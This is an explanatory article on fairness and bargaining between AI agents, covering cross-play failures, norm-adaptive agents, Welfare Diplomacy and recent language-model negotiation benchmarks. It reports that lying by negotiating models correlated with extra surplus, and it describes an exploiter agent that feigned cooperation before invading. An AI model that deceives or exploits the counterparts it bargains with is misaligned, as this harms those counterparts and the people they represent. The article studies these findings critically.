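In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents generally cooperated with partners from other training runs. In the other two environments, scores fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones. For example, LOLA agents cooperated in every cross-play pairing in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Bach or Stravinsky some runs settled on one concert and some on the other, and agents from runs that had settled on different concerts failed to coordinate.

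The cross-play scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game were as follows. The last row and column are for agents that could use either rule.

| First agent's rule | Second agent: total | Second agent: total with inequality penalty | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

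Two agents with different fairness rules scored 0.12 with the rules assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because the joint coins favour one of the agents. If the favoured agent maximises the total, it treats every coin its partner takes alone as a defection and punishes it. If the rules are swapped, the favoured agent would tolerate its partner taking coins alone, but the partner never does. So a disagreement about fairness doesn't always cause conflict, but it does when an agent claims more than its partner's rule allows.

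Some of the other evidence is weaker. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA learned mostly equal outcomes, and Stastny and colleagues labelled the runs slightly closer to the highest total as "utilitarian". Pairs with different labels failed only slightly more often than pairs with the same label. In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that insist on different concerts will certainly get nothing, but the researchers discarded tit-for-tat agents that had trained to maximize the total payoff but learned the equal outcome. These choices make the size of the effect hard to judge.

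Better training would not by itself settle a disagreement about fairness, because an agent that maximised its own rule perfectly would still clash with a partner that maximised a different one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that choosing between two bargaining solutions is a choice of axiom, not of optimiser.

### Norm-adaptive agents

The tit-for-tat agents had no good response to a partner that followed a different fairness rule. In Bach or Stravinsky, they didn't treat the partner's choice as a defection, so they never punished it, but they had no other way to react and kept going to separate concerts. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they treated the partner's behavior as a defection and punished it, although the partner was only following a different fair rule.

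Stastny and colleagues therefore designed norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. Their version, amTFT($\mathcal{W}$), has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. It begins with any rule in the set and then responds to its partner in two steps:

1. If the partner's behaviour fits a different welfare function, the agent picks its own rule again at random from its set.
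2. If the partner is really defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

Because of this order, the agent does not punish an honest disagreement. Suppose a flexible agent starts with Bach and meets one that always chooses Stravinsky. If the flexible agent picks either one with equal probability after each failure, the pair fails for two rounds on average. Two flexible agents that start with different rules also have a 1/2 chance of matching after each failure.

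In these experiments, coordination in Bach or Stravinsky failed only when the two agents' sets of rules did not overlap. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when one agent became flexible and to 0.91 when the other did. Adding a rule to an agent's set can therefore produce a Pareto improvement over a breakdown, so a principal who expects a breakdown has a reason to allow the addition.

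The method works only if a programmer lists the acceptable rules in advance and each agent knows its partner's rewards, which the partner may have reasons to misreport. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss the principles themselves instead, for example by debating the axioms behind different bargaining solutions.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent that meets a rigid one always ends up following the rigid one's rule, because only the flexible agent ever switches. Suppose player 1's principal can deploy an agent that insists on Bach or one that accepts either concert, and player 2's principal has the same choice with Stravinsky. If two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time, and we ignore the first few failed rounds, the average payoffs are:

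| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Choosing agents is a game of Chicken. Each principal does better with a rigid agent if the other's is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid, so the principals now disagree about which agent each should use instead of which concert to choose.

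The principals are still better off than in the original game. In this game's mixed equilibrium, each principal deploys a rigid agent with probability 1/3, so the agents fail to coordinate in only 1/9 of cases, compared with 5/9 in the original game's mixed equilibrium. The expected payoffs double, from (4/3, 2/3) to (8/3, 4/3).

An agent could also be only slightly flexible, picking its partner's favourite rule just one time in ten. This would get a more accommodating partner to move towards the agent's own rule, but against a rigid partner the agent would fail for ten rounds on average instead of two.

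Stastny and colleagues show that no design removes this trade-off. Suppose player 1 plays its half of an equilibrium in which both always hear Bach, and player 2 plays its half of one in which both always hear Stravinsky. Player 1 can't average more than 2 per round. If it could, it would gain by switching to its Bach strategy when both were playing the Stravinsky equilibrium, so that wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can't average more than 1. They can therefore get at most (2, 1), for instance by spending a third of their evenings at each concert and a third apart. Both (4, 1) and (2, 2) are Pareto improvements on that.

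To do better with a partner who insists on Stravinsky, player 1 would have to let her get a payoff of more than 1. But then she would gain by insisting on Stravinsky even if she would have accepted Bach. The limit of (2, 1) gives each player the payoff from its own worst efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues could guarantee the same to programs that renegotiate.

Agents can do much worse than this limit. If each permanently punishes any departure from its own rule, each will see the other's rule as a departure, and they will punish each other for the rest of the game.

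Refusing an unfair offer only some of the time wastes less money than always refusing it. In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed accepting a worse deal than you consider fair, as long as the other side also gets less than it would from the deal you consider fair. A responder in the ultimatum game can do this by refusing at random. Suppose she thinks an equal split of 100 dollars is fair and the proposer wants to keep 60. If she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, he expects just under 50 dollars, so he gains nothing by asking for more than half. If he sincerely believes that 60 is fair, they lose only about a sixth of the money on average.

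*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulates a game like Bach or Stravinsky in which some agents have no reason to change their choice after a round without reward, and learning agents have to adapt to these rigid partners. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between agents that are uncertain about each other, where a more favourable demand is more likely to be refused. They warn that general progress in AI may not solve such problems, because they come from incentives and not from a lack of ability.

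### Welfare Diplomacy

Rival efficient outcomes also occur in games with many more choices than two concerts. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers negotiate and fight over provinces called supply centres, and only one player can win. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring so that everyone can do well. Each year, a player gets one point for every supply centre it holds, minus one for every military unit it keeps. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its total points, whatever the others get. Disarming therefore raises a player's score, provided nobody invades.

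Mukobi and colleagues proved that a simplified board has efficient equilibria that favour different players. Each of seven players starts with a home centre and one unit and can move into a neighbouring neutral centre, but two of them, $i$ and $j$, share the same one. Suppose everyone except $i$ takes a neutral centre on the first turn and all players disarm in the first winter. From then on, $i$ gets 1 point a year and the others get 2 each.

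Nobody can gain by deviating alone, because the other players would rearm and take the deviator's centres. (The proof excludes games that last exactly three years.) The outcome is also efficient, since the players' points add up to the number of centres, the most they can get in a year. The same is true if $i$ and $j$ change places. Over ten years, one gets 20 points and the other 10. If both try to enter the shared centre and block each other throughout the game, each has one centre and one unit, and gets no points.

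The two equilibria are mirror images for $i$ and $j$, so tossing a coin would be an obvious compromise, as in the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The full board, however, has 34 centres, which seven players can't divide equally, and Mukobi and colleagues expect disputes there too, for instance over the Balkans. Their benchmark policy gives five centres to every player except Italy, which gets four.

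In the experiments, each language model played five games with copies of itself. GPT-4 had the best results, measured by the product of the players' points, and its copies rarely argued about centres. In one game, Austria planned to move into Bulgaria but gave way as soon as Turkey announced the same plan.

Agents that give way this readily avoid disputes with one another, but they also reward anyone who takes advantage of them. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that played like GPT-4 until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a policy trained for conquest. A single exploiter scored more points than it would have by cooperating. The GPT-4 players often failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to the invader.

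Other researchers have since reused the game. *DSGBench* (2025) includes it in a wider benchmark of strategic games, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses the game to evaluate translations between players.

### Tests with newer agents

Today's language models differ from the agents of 2021 in two ways that might help. They can talk before they act, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same human writing, so they may share conventions that separately trained agents lacked.

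The evidence from Bach or Stravinsky is mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, whereas people typically take turns. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 0.47 to 0.60 when playing copies of itself in a group of games that included this one, on a scale where 0 is the worst equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. It scored at least 0.86 in four other types of game. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that talking consistently helped models in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to hurt them in Bach or Stravinsky, which had fewer runs. Talking may help less when the players want different outcomes.

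Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, made a direct comparison between self-play and cross-play. Two models exchange up to five messages each and then buy resources from a shared pool for their private projects. If together they order more of a resource than there is, both get nothing for that round. The table shows their joint reward as a percentage of the maximum, for scenarios in which their goals conflicted strongly and for scenarios in which they were fully compatible:

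| Pair | Strong conflict | Compatible goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2 | 94.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 56.8 | 76.1 |
| Sonnet with GPT-5 mini | 79.8 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen | 74.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen with Sonnet | 63.8 | 85.1 |

Under strong conflict, mixed pairs did at least as well as either model paired with itself, the reverse of the 2021 pattern. The best mixed pair did well mainly because it ordered too much in only 10.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 22.7 per cent for GPT-5 mini paired with itself. It reached the joint maximum slightly less often than the GPT-5 mini pair.

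These results don't refute Stastny and colleagues, because nobody gave the models different fairness rules. Yao and colleagues also designed the scenarios so that the best joint outcome could favour either agent equally, which makes taking turns an obvious solution. The experiment does show that cross-play isn't always worse than self-play when interests conflict.

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) came closer to studying agents that discuss principles. Two language models spent three rounds negotiating how to divide intensive-care beds, medicines and nursing hours among eight patients. One was told to follow an ethical framework, such as maximising total welfare or helping the worst-off. The other had either no framework or a prompt that favoured certain demographic groups over medical need. Their final allocation could satisfy standards of fairness that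 neither agent would have met alone, although agents with a framework didn't consistently follow it.

The models in the hospital experiment had no stake in the result and lost nothing by disagreeing, so they had no reason to hold out for a better deal. A harder test would give each agent a different rule, a principal who benefits from that rule, and a real loss if the talks fail. There seems to be no published test of this kind with current models.

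## How language-model agents create and divide gains

Several tests from 2025 and 2026, unlike the hospital experiment, give each language model a stake in the result, usually by making one a buyer and the other a seller. These tests can measure whether the agents reach a deal, how much joint surplus the deal creates, and how they share it. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

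### What a price can and cannot do

Some tests let agents negotiate only over price. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), for example, language models haggle over real consumer products. Once two agents have decided to trade, every price is Pareto efficient, because a change that helps the buyer hurts the seller by the same amount. These tests can therefore show who gets more, but not whether the agents can improve a deal for both sides.

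*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark in which agents negotiate contracts with several terms. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Some have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. Each buyer has a secret maximum price and each seller has a secret minimum. Each agent also has secret weights for how much it values the other terms, such as the length of a lease. The agents exchange messages and full draft contracts for up to 20 rounds, and they have a deal when both sides propose the same contract.

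Suppose that the contract sets a price $p$ and other terms $T$. The buyer's and seller's payoffs are

$$U_b = V - p + B(T), \qquad U_s = p - C + S(T),$$

where $V$ and $C$ are their price limits and $B(T)$ and $S(T)$ are what the other terms are worth to them. The sum of the payoffs is

$$U_b + U_s = V - C + B(T) + S(T).$$

The price cancels out of the total surplus, so it only moves surplus between the two sides. The other terms can change the total if the two sides value them differently.

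For example, suppose a tenant would pay up to 1,500 dollars a month for a flat on a short lease, and the landlord would accept 1,300. At a rent of 1,400, each gains 100. Now suppose a long lease is worth 50 dollars a month less to the tenant and 150 more to the landlord. With a long lease and a rent of 1,300, each gains 150. If they argue only about the rent, they will miss this improvement and get only two thirds of the possible surplus.

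### Many deals, little surplus

Liu and colleagues tested five models, each of which played both the buyers and the sellers. The agents failed to agree within 20 rounds in only 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of tasks, and negotiations took between three and seven rounds on average. But the contracts they agreed on achieved an average of only 57 to 67 per cent of the maximum joint surplus.

Even these figures are flattering, because some deals left the buyer or the seller worse off than no deal. The third column of this table counts such deals, and all failed negotiations, as zero:

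| Model | Timeouts | Mean joint surplus | Worse-off side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 0.54 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 0.41 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 0.43 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 0.35 | 24% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 0.29 | 29% |

InternVL3-38B's agreements had a mean joint surplus of 0.57. Timeouts alone would lower this to about 0.52, but the figure in the table is 0.29. Since no deal can score more than 1, at least a fifth of the model's tasks must have failed for some other reason, most likely because one side accepted a contract it should have refused. A low timeout rate is therefore weak evidence that agents can reach acceptable deals.

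The agents did worse in larger markets. Gemini's mean joint surplus fell from 0.58 with one buyer and one seller to 0.52 when there were more. Liu and colleagues measured the surplus in these larger markets against the best possible pairing, so part of the difficulty is choosing whom to deal with.

Before each message, the agents wrote private notes on the other side's likely limits and tactics. When Liu and colleagues removed this step for Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, the model's overall score out of 100 fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in the smaller tasks and from 23.2 to 17.5 in the larger ones. A more elaborate method, which simulated the opponent's replies, added only 1.4 points on a subset of the tasks.

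Even ideal bargainers may be unable to average 1, because private information usually prevents bargainers from realizing the full surplus. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also all released stronger models than the five tested. These newer models may score higher on AgenticPay, but there seem to be no published results for them.

### How balanced the deals were

Liu and colleagues also counted the agreements that were both nearly efficient ($r_b + r_s \geq 0.95$) and reasonably balanced ($r_b r_s \geq 0.20$), where $r_b$ and $r_s$ are the buyer's and seller's payoffs as fractions of the maximum joint surplus.

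At most 8.9 per cent of any model's agreements were both near the Pareto frontier and balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came near the frontier most often, in 21.2 per cent of its agreements, but only 8.5 per cent of all its agreements met both criteria. GPT-5.4 came near the frontier in 14.5 per cent of its agreements and met both criteria in 8.1 per cent. More than half of GPT-5.4's near-frontier agreements were therefore balanced, compared with two fifths of Claude's.

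"Balanced" is a generous word here. On the frontier, the two fractions add up to 1, so the most uneven split that passes is given by

$$x(1-x) = 0.20, \qquad x = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{0.2}}{2} \approx 0.72 \text{ or } 0.28.$$

A deal that gives one side 72 per cent of the surplus and the other 28 per cent passes the test. The tenant and landlord's short lease would fail, even though they gained 100 dollars each, because each got only a third of the possible surplus and the product of their shares is 0.11. A failing result therefore doesn't show whether a deal is unfair or inefficient.

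The last column of the table gives a cleaner measure, the average payoff of the worse-off side divided by the average joint surplus. Equal splits would give 50 per cent, and random splits would give about 25 per cent. The models' figures are between 24 and 29 per cent, so their splits were about as uneven as random ones.

The agents weren't necessarily greedy, because neither side could see the other's payoffs and so neither could tell how even a split was. Which side did better also varied by model. Buyers scored higher when Gemini negotiated, and sellers scored higher when Claude or Qwen did.

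### When equal shares waste resources

An agent that doesn't know what the other side wants can still propose to split everything down the middle. Suppose that two builders have six planks and six bricks between them. One makes tables, which need three planks each, and the other makes ovens, which need three bricks each. If each takes three planks and three bricks, they make one table and one oven. If the first takes all the planks and the second takes all the bricks, they make two of each. Splitting the goods equally leaves both builders worse off, although the alternative is just as equal in what it earns them. (The egalitarian solution equalises gains, not goods, so it would choose the second division.)

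Yao and colleagues looked for this mistake in their game, where agents buy shared resources for private projects. The two agents asked for identical quantities of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. They call an equal split that falls short in this way perfunctory fairness, and it occurred in 6.1 per cent of all rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose equal splits most often, in 15.9 per cent of rounds, and GPT-5 mini least often, in 10.7 per cent.

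About 48 per cent of all rounds missed the best joint result, averaged over all pairs and levels of conflict. The rate for equal splits was 48.8 per cent, so they were about as likely to fail as the agents' other outcomes. They account for only about one in eight of the suboptimal rounds.

Hidden preferences explain part of the problem. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, each other's projects from the start, perfunctory fairness fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds, and the pair's joint reward rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent of the maximum. But the pair reached the best joint result no more often (50.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 52.9 before). The agents now tended to settle on an early plan and keep it. In rounds where they could have improved on a mediocre result, they repeated the same purchases 46.7 per cent of the time, up from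 23.1.

Limited reasoning ability doesn't explain the failures either, because Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it had full information. The models seem to have trouble making a plan together and keeping to it. Sometimes an agent proposed a division, its partner accepted, and the agent then bought something else. The agents also rarely took turns getting the higher reward, which went to a different agent from one round to the next in only 16.3 per cent of cases.

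Under strong conflict, being able to exchange messages still raised the models' joint reward from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent of the maximum.

### Recovering Nash's solution from human bargaining

Software could also propose a division directly, without haggling, but a system trained on records of human negotiations may learn to imitate people's mistakes. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) tried to correct for this with a diffusion model, a program that turns random numbers step by step into something like its training data, in this case a pair of payoffs. In the last steps, their method pushes the pair towards a larger product of gains and away from payoffs below the disagreement point.

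They used two collections of human negotiations. In CaSiNo, pairs of people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Deal or No Deal, they divide books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. Singh and colleagues report the average product of gains as a percentage of the product at Nash's solution:

| Dataset | Without the correction | With the correction |
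|---|---|---|
| Artificial examples | 24.3% | 99.4% |
| CaSiNo | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.5% | 88.7% |

Singh and colleagues' explanation for the 5.6 per cent, that humans bargain cautiously, is hard to believe. On a scale from 0 (getting nothing) to 1 (getting everything), two campers who shared every item equally would get about 0.5 each, for a product of 0.25. The uncorrected model's average product was 0.02, which suggests that it imitated people badly. The corrected model's average was 0.27, only slightly better than equal sharing.

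The standard of comparison is also doubtful. Three of the four percentages for human data equal the average product divided by 0.5. If Singh and colleagues used 0.5 as the best possible product for every pair, two campers with identical tastes could never reach it. Any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so their product can't exceed 0.25.

The model also produces only payoffs, not a list of who gets which items. Someone would still have to find a division of the food, water and firewood that yields those payoffs, and there may not be one. The result for artificial examples, where the frontier is known exactly, is therefore much more convincing than the other two.

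### Creating surplus in a job negotiation

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from negotiation courses at a business school, so models can be compared with trained people. In one case, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate over salary, bonus, start date, location, job assignment and benefits. They want opposite things on some issues and the same thing on others. Twenty-three pairs of students averaged 87.4 per cent of the maximum joint surplus.

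Each of 13 models then played the case 20 times against a copy of itself. Zhu and colleagues also tested the models with extra software that tracks the other side's preferences and plans each round. Here is a selection of the results:

| Negotiators | Joint surplus, model alone | Joint surplus, with extra software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
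| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, and six models did significantly worse. With the extra software, no model did significantly worse.

These averages include only verified deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed all 20 of its deals without the software but only 12 with it. If the missing deals count as zero, its average falls from 75 to 52 per cent when the software is added, instead of rising to 86. For Grok 3, which closed 19 deals without the software and 15 with it, the average falls from about 81 to 72 per cent. Some deals may be missing because of errors in the final paperwork, but the software helped these models less than it appears to in the table.

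The results look much better than those from AgenticPay, partly because Zhu and colleagues screened 326 models and kept only those that could both complete this same job negotiation and walk away from a land sale in which no acceptable deal existed. Agents can also create surplus more easily when some terms suit both sides than when every gain requires a trade.

### Claiming surplus from other models and from people

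Zhu and colleagues also had different models negotiate with each other in three cases: another job offer, a licence for an invention, and a contractor's price for a job. From the results, they estimated a skill score $\theta$ for each model. If neither the roles nor the speaking order gave anyone an advantage, model $i$'s expected share of the surplus against model $j$ would be

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

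GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.22, and ERNIE 4.5 had the lowest, −0.36. If the two bargained with each other, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would get 64 per cent of the surplus and ERNIE 4.5 would get 36 per cent. Most pairs were more evenly matched. A later release isn't always a better bargainer, since GPT-5.2 would get only about 45 per cent against GPT-5. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage, whereas in Rubinstein's model it is an advantage.

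Skill at claiming surplus differed from skill at creating it. When Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated with itself, it created less surplus than the students did. Yet it had the highest score for claiming surplus in the two cases with several issues, by a small margin. If Opus faces a weaker model, its principal may be pleased with a large share of a deal that could have been better for both sides.

Lying seems to have given negotiators a slight advantage. Other language models judged whether the negotiators had lied, and a typical difference in lying between two opponents was associated with about 2 percentage points more surplus for the one that lied more. A worse reputation, as rated by the judges, was associated with a similar gain. This is only a correlation, but if the advantage is real, training agents to claim as much as possible could also train them to deceive.

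GPT-5 also negotiated against students. When it was buying a property and only the price was negotiable, it took 60.3 per cent of the surplus. In a multi-issue job negotiation, with the extra software, it took 46.2 per cent, a difference from an equal split that could be due to chance. The students had just been coached in multi-issue negotiation, so the two results don't show that people are generally better at complex deals than at haggling.

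### Patience and the size of the prize

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measures how models bargain when neither side knows the other's limit. Each model faced five opponents. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67 per cent of the remaining surplus in each round, finished in 5.7 rounds on average, and got 24.3 per cent of the surplus in the deals it closed. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up 43 per cent per round, took 7.1 rounds, and got 72.6 per cent.

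This fits Rubinstein's result that the more patient player gets more, although a model that loses nothing by waiting has no obvious reason to be impatient. Holding out also lost some deals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7 per cent. OpenAI's o3 seems to have avoided this by opening at three times its cost, far above the others, and then conceding enough to close the deal.

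A model's share can also change with the amount at stake. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has OpenAI models bargain as a buyer and a seller in a supply chain. When the retail price rose from 60 to 120, the available margin rose from 30 to 90 and the buyer's average share of it from 39.9 to 52.7 per cent. The change in share was larger for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini than for the strongest model tested.

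Constant shares could come from either habit or strategy. The paper treats them as a sign of habits from training, arguing that a rational agent would bargain harder for a larger prize. But a larger prize gives both sides more reason to bargain harder, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all leave the shares unchanged if payoffs were proportional to money and both fallbacks were zero. The shift towards buyers is more puzzling because none of these solutions predicts it.

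### How a new model can shift the balance

If some models bargain better than others, a new release can change what people get even if they don't adopt it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies this using about 80,000 recorded games between 13 models. In its hypothetical market, two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to act for them, and a regulator chooses the rules. For each set of rules, the recorded payoffs define a game between Alice and Bob, and the regulator picks the rules whose equilibrium is fairest or most efficient.

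In one example, Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50, and the fairness score is a perfect 1.00. Then a new model becomes available to both. Under the old rules, Alice would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which nobody uses it and fairness is 0.990. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46, so the model's availability has helped her at his expense even though neither uses it.

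Shapira and colleagues compared more than 50,000 such releases and found that many helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about 30 per cent of these cases, nobody used the new model in the final equilibrium. Letting the regulator ban one model made this more common, raising the rate from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent in bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness.

Language models actually played the games, but Alice, Bob and the regulator were hypothetical. The calculation assumes that people know how every pair of models would perform, that they choose in equilibrium, and that the regulator changes the rules whenever this would improve the score, however slightly. An actual regulator would probably not change a market's rules to raise fairness from 0.976 to 0.990. The simpler finding that a release can help one side at the other's expense depends only on the first two assumptions.

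### A trial with real goods

Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how to negotiate. Each employee then got an agent that haggled with the others' agents without further instructions, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the agents made 186 deals with a total value of more than $4,000.

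Anthropic ran four versions of the market, but only one determined the real exchanges. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know this at first. Because the models were assigned at random, the differences in results between them are unlikely to be due to some people having better goods or more experience.

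VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents made about two more deals on average than Haiku agents. Making more deals doesn't by itself show that the Opus agents took more of the surplus in each one. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger model also got better terms, and that the people who lost out didn't notice.

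That is plausible, because a seller whose agent gets 30 dollars for a lamp doesn't learn that the buyer would have paid 45, or that a better agent might have got 40. The trial involved 69 colleagues trading small items, so it can't show how large the gap would be when strangers negotiate over a salary or a house.
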